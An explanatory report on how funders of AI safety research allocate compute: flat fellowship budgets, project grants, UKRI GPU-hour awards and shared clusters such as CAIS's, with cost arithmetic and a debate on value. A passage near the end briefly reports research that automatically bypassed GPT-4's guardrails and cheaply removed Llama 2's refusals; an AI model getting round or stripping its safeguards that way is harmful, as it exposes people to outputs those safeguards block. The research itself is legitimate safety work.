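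$15,000 a month pays for about 7.5 H100s running around the clock at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. The MATS fellowship's maximum of $16,000 a month on its technical tracks would pay for eight. Neither programme has explained how it chose its figure. They recruit from largely the same pool of people, so one may have matched the other.

A flat sum is easy to administer, and it suits fellowships because nobody knows what the projects will be when the programme sets its budget. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas to fellows after they arrive, and first-time researchers have no earlier project to base cost estimates on.

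The drawback is that project costs vary far more than the budgets do. A monthly budget of $15,000 would train more than 300 model organisms like those in AuditBench, even at the higher estimate of $48 each. It would pay for only about 37 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack with Claude Mythos Preview, at an estimated $400 each. Halving the uncertainty in AISI's result would take about 40 attempts.

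Suppose 12 fellows get $60,000 each, or $720,000 in total. Eight study small models and need $6,000 each, three need $40,000 each, and one tests expensive agents and needs $200,000. Together they need $368,000, about half the budget. But if they can't transfer money to each other, the fellow testing agents is $140,000 short while the other 11 have $492,000 left over.

Pooling the money fixes this, and Anthropic gave its first cohort of fellows a shared budget. With the 10 to 15 fellows it planned for, the pool would have been $100,000 to $150,000 a month. Someone then has to decide which fellows may spend more than the average, which requires some of the case-by-case judgement that a flat sum was meant to avoid.

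A fixed allowance also makes it hard to learn what projects need. If most fellows spend close to $60,000, the allowance may be about right, or their projects may have grown to fill it.

### A sum for each project

Grant programmes usually let applicants estimate their own costs, within wide limits. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It expected to decide faster on some requests that covered only research expenses. Graduate students could also apply, for example for the extra compute needed for a more ambitious project.

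The UK's Alignment Project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and was willing to consider more. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants first gave only a rough estimate and a short justification. Shortlisted applicants then prepared a detailed budget, typically over three weeks, with help from an AISI expert who had no vote on the final decision. AISI told applicants that asking for more money would not hurt their chances if they could fully justify it.

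That assurance protects researchers whose work is expensive. Without it, an applicant might cut repeat runs or pick a smaller model to look like better value. But it also gives applicants a reason to ask for more than they need. They can have money left over, but if they run short, they have to submit a new request with a rationale, a revised budget and an impact assessment, and may not get the money.

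Larger requests still reduce the number of projects the programme can fund. The original £15 million could have funded 15 projects at £1 million each or 300 at £50,000. If compute makes up a tenth of a £450,000 grant, which is about the average award, doubling the compute line adds £45,000. If every applicant did that, £15 million would fund about 30 projects instead of 33. Padding the compute line therefore does little harm when most of the money goes on salaries, but much more when compute is most of the request.

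Minimum grant sizes cause a different problem. The fine-tuning experiment in the earlier example takes 480 H100-hours, or about $1,300 at October's price. Even if the whole project used 40 times as much compute, the highest ratio measured in recent projects, it would cost about $52,600, barely above the $50,000 at the bottom of Open Philanthropy's usual range. Many fine-tuning and interpretability projects are far too small to reach that level on compute alone, so researchers have to combine several projects, ask for salaries as well, or find a funder that gives smaller grants.

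Bundling can be reasonable because errors in separate estimates partly cancel out. If a researcher plans ten small projects with equal budgets and two cost five times what she expected, the bundle costs 1.8 times her estimate. Separate grants would have covered only a fifth of the cost of each of those two.

The timing of a grant's payments can matter as much as its size. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on milestones, and makes one advance payment only in exceptional cases. This limits waste because the funder keeps any money a project doesn't spend. But a group that spends £40,000 on one large training run has to cover the bill until it is reimbursed. A university can usually do that, but a three-person nonprofit may have to split up the run or delay it.

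The Alignment Project also won't pay for equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends, which pushes grantees towards renting. Renting is cheaper for a short project anyway. Eight A100s rented continuously for 18 months cost about $142,000 at $1.35 an hour each, while a machine with eight of them cost just under $200,000 to buy in 2024. Buying becomes cheaper after about two years, before counting electricity and staff, so a lab that wins one grant after another may pay more than it needs to under this rule.

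In addition to grant money, the project has what AISI calls a substantial compute budget with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and other providers, without giving an amount. AISI also lists AWS among the project's financial backers. Applicants may request dedicated hardware if their work needs it for safety or security. Compute estimates based on cash have to be adjusted for credits, because Amazon credits can buy less than half as much H100 time as the same amount of cash.

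In its AI safety call, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences lets applicants request either money for compute or, if there is room, access to its own machines. A researcher with irregular workloads might prefer the money, while one who needs many connected GPUs for a few weeks might prefer the machines. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, the call has one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more, each for one to three years.

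Fixed tiers probably influence how much applicants request. A joint call from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others offers up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. It funds research on risks from interactions among many AI agents. These projects are expensive, and their budgets are hard to forecast because token costs multiply with the number of agents. An applicant who estimates $320,000 has to either shrink the study to fit the lower tier or find reasons to expand it.

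### A block of GPU-hours

Public computing programmes usually award computing time instead of money. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the newer Zenith in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funding body, runs the application process.

UKRI publishes allocation sizes for two AIRR access routes. The Gateway route gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours on either Isambard-AI or Zenith, for use within three months (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). The AI Open Access route gives 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI over six or 12 months (UKRI, *AIRR compute opportunity*).

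These totals are easier to picture as a number of GPUs running without a break:

GPUs held continuously = GPU-hours ÷ hours in the period

| Route | GPU-hours | Period | GPUs held continuously | Value at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | 4.6 | $27,400 |
| Gateway with maximum top-up | 15,000 | 3 months | 6.8 | $41,100 |
| Open Access, smallest award | 50,000 | 12 months | 5.7 | $137,000 |
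| Open Access, smallest award | 50,000 | 6 months | 11.4 | $137,000 |
| Open Access, largest award | 1,400,000 | 12 months | 160 | $3.8 million |
| Open Access, largest award | 1,400,000 | 6 months | 320 | $3.8 million |

The dollar values assume that Nvidia's GH200 is worth the same as its H100, so they don't apply to Zenith, which the University of Cambridge built with AMD. An hour on Zenith may be worth more or less, and researchers may have to adapt code written for Nvidia's chips.

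The Gateway award is close to what other funders give one person. It provides nearly five GPUs, while Anthropic's fellowship pays for seven or eight and MATS for up to eight. The 2024 NSF workshop suggested that four to eight H100s are typically needed. None of these bodies has published a calculation, so their figures may be similar only because people in the field share a rule of thumb.

For most safety projects of the kinds estimated earlier, 10,000 hours is more than enough. The personality study that ran on Isambard-AI used 392 hours, including its failed runs. Building a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B could exceed 10,000 hours. One successful run takes about 3,844 H100-hours, so a project that used five times that amount would need more than 19,000.

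A Gateway project can receive at most 15,000 hours and an Open Access project starts at 50,000, so a researcher who needs 20,000 fits neither. She would have to cut her plans, apply twice with separate projects, inflate her request, or look for another route. Google's first Gemma Scope collection, which used roughly 35,000 H100-hours, would also have fallen in this gap.

Open Access is a poor fit for safety research in other ways too. Its priorities are scientific fields such as materials science, fusion energy and medical research, and AI for scientific discovery. Assessors also look for past GPU use and evidence that the research can't progress without more GPUs, which favours people who already have access. The Gateway route suits safety researchers better because its suggested topics include algorithms that resist attacks or explain their decisions, and first-time users of the AIRR machines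 get priority.

Both routes exclude some of the researchers who have the least compute. A Gateway project leader needs an employment contract that outlasts the project, and an Open Access leader needs a contract or a substantial relationship with an eligible organisation. Gateway also requires organisations outside academia to cover part of the project's costs. For a small organisation doing industrial research, compute can make up at most 70% of the total. If UKRI valued 10,000 hours at $27,400, a small nonprofit doing such research would need a project costing at least $39,100 and would have to cover the other $11,700 itself, though salaries would presumably count towards that.

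Good proposals also aren't guaranteed a block. UKRI sorts applications into three tiers and uses partial randomisation within the top two when hours are short. A lottery among similar proposals is a reasonable way to save reviewers' time, but it makes planning harder. A group that has hired someone to run the experiments may have to wait for another round, and Gateway applicants who miss out have to apply again.

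The Gateway's top-up rule is meant to correct low estimates using actual use. A project that has used more than 90% of its hours can request 50% more, once, if it has enough time left to use them. The rule favours researchers who use their hours early. Someone who uses 10,000 hours at a steady rate passes 90% with about nine days left. With the top-up she would have 6,000 hours left, and using them in nine days would take 27 GPUs running continuously. Someone who reached 90% after six weeks could use the same 6,000 hours on about five GPUs.

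UKRI also suggests using the Gateway route to test and time code before applying for a larger allocation. This guards against estimates based on a chip's advertised speed. An applicant could also use three months of records to calculate her own ratio of total to reported compute, at least for early work.

### A place on a shared cluster

A funder can also pay for a whole cluster and let the researchers divide it up. Open Philanthropy has done this twice for Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, whose lab works on AI safety. In March 2022, it recommended $1,443,540 over three years for Hofvarpnir Studios to create and maintain a cluster for the lab and for researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. The second grant, of $2,587,634 over three years, went to the university in May 2025 for the lab to buy compute, according to Good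 Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025).

The yearly amount rose 79%, from about $481,000 to $863,000. The lab's need for compute may not have risen by the same proportion. The first grant covered the work of an outside organisation that built and ran the machines, while the second was for buying compute, and the price and speed of chips changed in between.

At October 2026 prices, the second grant would rent about 36 H100s or 73 A100s continuously for three years. It could instead buy about 104 A100s at the 2024 price of just under $200,000 for a machine with eight, but that would leave almost no money for electricity or staff. Owned machines keep working after the grant ends and would have protected the lab from the 35% rise in H100 rental prices during 2026, but they tie the lab to one generation of chips.

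If 20 people shared the second grant equally, each would have about $43,000 of compute a year. An Anthropic fellow's monthly allowance comes to $180,000 over a year, about four times as much. The comparison understates how much compute a cluster user can use, because users can borrow each other's share. A student who needs 30 GPUs for a week can have them if her colleagues are writing papers, and nobody has to predict which student will need them.

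The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a cluster for researchers at many universities. It has 32 machines with eight A100s each, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. If they ran all year, those 256 GPUs would deliver about 2.24 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $3 million to rent at $1.35 per GPU-hour.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says it sets no limit on the GPUs or GPU-hours that people with an approved project can use, though it restricts participants in training programmes and other early-career users to a small part of the cluster. A project leader can add up to four collaborators without further approval. To keep their access, leaders have to report on their research three times a year, after major conference deadlines. CAIS considers a team's past output when it decides on extensions.

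Without limits on hours, access to GPUs depends on the queue. Scheduling software ranks waiting jobs by size, time waited and the group's recent use compared with other groups, with larger jobs ranked lower. A group that requests more GPUs than it needs uses up its priority faster and waits longer next time. Waiting therefore discourages excess requests somewhat as a price would. A researcher with an urgent experiment can't pay more to go first, but she can ask CAIS staff to move her job up.

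The approach removes the need for a per-project estimate, and hours that one group doesn't use go to another. But it can't guarantee compute at a particular time. Demand peaks before conference deadlines, and CAIS warns that reserving GPUs then may be difficult or impossible.

An average share is easy to calculate but depends on how many people are active. The cluster had supported about 350 researchers by the end of 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). That total covers its whole lifetime, so fewer were probably using it at any one time. The table shows what an equal split would give each user, including the effect of shrinking the cluster to a hypothetical 80 GPUs:

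| A100s | Active users | GPU-hours per user per year | Value at $1.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 350 | 6,400 | $8,600 |
| 256 | 150 | 15,000 | $20,200 |
| 80 | 150 | 4,700 | $6,300 |

Even the smallest of these shares would fully cover several projects described earlier, such as the steering study, which used 250 hours on slower A40s. It would not cover a large training project, and a few heavy users would probably take far more than an equal share.

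Jobs can also run for at most 48 hours unless staff approve an exception, which makes long training runs harder than the total suggests. Pre-training the billion-parameter Pythia model takes about 18 days on four A100s, so a researcher would have to split the run into nine jobs and might queue for each. Fine-tuning a mid-sized model takes about an hour, so the limit doesn't affect it.

CAIS now gives new external users access to its cluster only if they already hold an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a condition that has little to do with how much compute they need. This saves CAIS the work of assessing applicants, but researchers who already have a grant are less likely than others to be short of compute. A student or independent researcher with no grant would gain more from the same compute time.

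### Allocations that researchers cannot use

Even when funders grant enough GPU-hours, a researcher may be unable to use them, often because she lacks something much cheaper than the chips. Google's TPU Research Cloud programme lends researchers the company's own AI chips for free, but they pay for data storage and for the small ordinary machines that control the chips. Google calls these costs "generally minimal", but the Alignment Forum commenter mentioned earlier blamed fees of a few hundred dollars a month for the many free chips that went unused.

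A few hundred dollars a month for the cloud services needed to use loaned TPUs is minor for a lab with a cloud account but can be prohibitive for a student with no budget. If Google lent a student 32 TPUv3s, which have about the same peak speed as four H100s, the services would cost $3,600 a year at $300 a month. Renting the H100s would cost about $96,000 a year, so a funder could make the loan usable for about 4% of that amount. It is unclear how often service costs leave loaned chips idle, since the evidence is one comment with no count of idle chips. Some researchers may also have left the chips unused because their code didn't run on TPUs.

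Storage can be a similar obstacle. Each CAIS user gets 500 gigabytes by default, just enough for the activations of 50 million tokens at one location in Gemma 2 2B. Google's researchers would need about 110 terabytes for the activations at one location in the larger Gemma 2 9B. That is an eighth of the cluster's file system and four times the fast local disk of one machine. CAIS usually decides on requests for more storage within two or three days, but it could hardly grant that much to many people.

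Slow storage leaves GPUs idle even when there is enough space, which is why Lieberum and colleagues built their own system for loading data. If a cluster's storage supplied data at half the speed a job needed, the GPUs would wait about half the time, and each useful A100-hour would in effect cost $2.70 instead of $1.35. When an allocation is measured in GPU-hours, the waiting time counts as compute delivered.

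Researchers can also lose GPU-hours to deadlines. If a Gateway researcher spends the first six of her 13 weeks preparing data and code, and her code can use only four GPUs at a time, she can use at most about 4,700 of her 10,000 GPU-hours in the remaining seven weeks. The other 5,300, worth about $14,500, expire. UKRI does not let projects postpone their start after it makes the award, and it grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances.

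Expired hours aren't always wasted. UKRI considers the overall usage of its machines when deciding how many new Gateway projects to approve, so it can promise the same hours to more people if it expects some to go unused. The risk is that too many of them will try to use their hours at once. UKRI also reserves the right to pause Open Access projects when urgent national work needs the machine.

### Whether large compute budgets buy enough insight

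Some people who support AI safety research think its compute budgets are too generous. *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares compute spending with other uses of the money. The author notes that $5,000 or $10,000 is comparable to what one committed donor gives in a year, and begins to rival the cost of saving a life through the most effective health charities. The author also asks what discovery would be worth $50,000 of compute, and whether a funder should expect a clear account of how an experiment would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

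The author's main complaint is that organisations usually think about which role they need before hiring, but may spend a similar sum on an experiment without checking whether it could matter. The author had heard of compute bills that would reach a high yearly salary within a month, or even days.

One commenter replied that a $10,000 compute bill was very unlikely to make an otherwise worthwhile project not worth doing, because salaries are usually far higher. If a project needs $150,000 of a researcher's time and $10,000 of compute, the compute cost changes the decision only if the project is worth between $150,000 and $160,000, and nobody can value research that precisely.

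This works for a typical project but not for all. In the first Anthropic cohort, each fellow received $2,100 a week, or about $54,600 over six months, less than the $60,000 budgeted for their research costs. Mentors' time and office space add to the cost of people, but compute was clearly no longer a minor expense. The reply also concerns whole projects, while the post was about single experiments, and a project can be well worth funding even if its last $5,000 of runs adds nothing.

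Another commenter would give very little further philanthropic money to compute-based experiments of any size. The commenter argued that AI companies already run many of them, and that experiments on current models can't address the "sharp left turn", a predicted point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise much further than the training that made it safe. This argument would also make it hard to justify the salaries of people who run such experiments, so it concerns research priorities more than compute budgets. Funders can reject it if they doubt that such a turn will happen or think experiments could give some warning of it.

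Some CAIS-supported projects count against the claim that companies already do the work. One showed that an automatic method could bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other systems, and the New York Times covered it. Another nearly eliminated Llama 2's refusals for a few hundred dollars and came up in discussions at a US Senate forum on AI. Companies have less incentive than outside researchers to publish weaknesses in their own products. However, CAIS chose to highlight these successes, and the Llama project also shows that an influential result can be cheap.

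A rough average for the cluster is much higher. CAIS says it supported 77 papers in 2024. If all 256 GPUs had run all year, the average would be about 29,000 A100-hours per paper, or about $39,000 at the 2026 rental price. That is roughly two and a half times what the median paper in Hao and colleagues' survey would use if its four GPUs ran continuously. Actual use per paper must be lower, since no cluster is busy all the time. Some of the compute also went to projects that finished later or never produced a paper, and a few large projects may account for most of it.

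Studies of academic AI research in general partly support the objection. Hao and colleagues conclude that more GPUs do not inherently lead to higher research impact, and Chen and colleagues found that ten times the hardware was associated with a small rise in citation rank. But citations measure attention from other researchers. A safety evaluation that persuades a company to delay a release may earn few citations, and a funder would still consider it a good use of compute.

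Checking experiments more carefully also costs money. If a reviewer's time is worth $150 an hour, spending an hour on each $300 experiment pays for itself only if she stops at least half of them, and only useless ones. For $10,000 runs, stopping one in 67 is enough. CAIS already approves each project before it starts and rules out work that would mainly make AI more capable, but once a project is approved, the team can run as many experiments as the queue allows.
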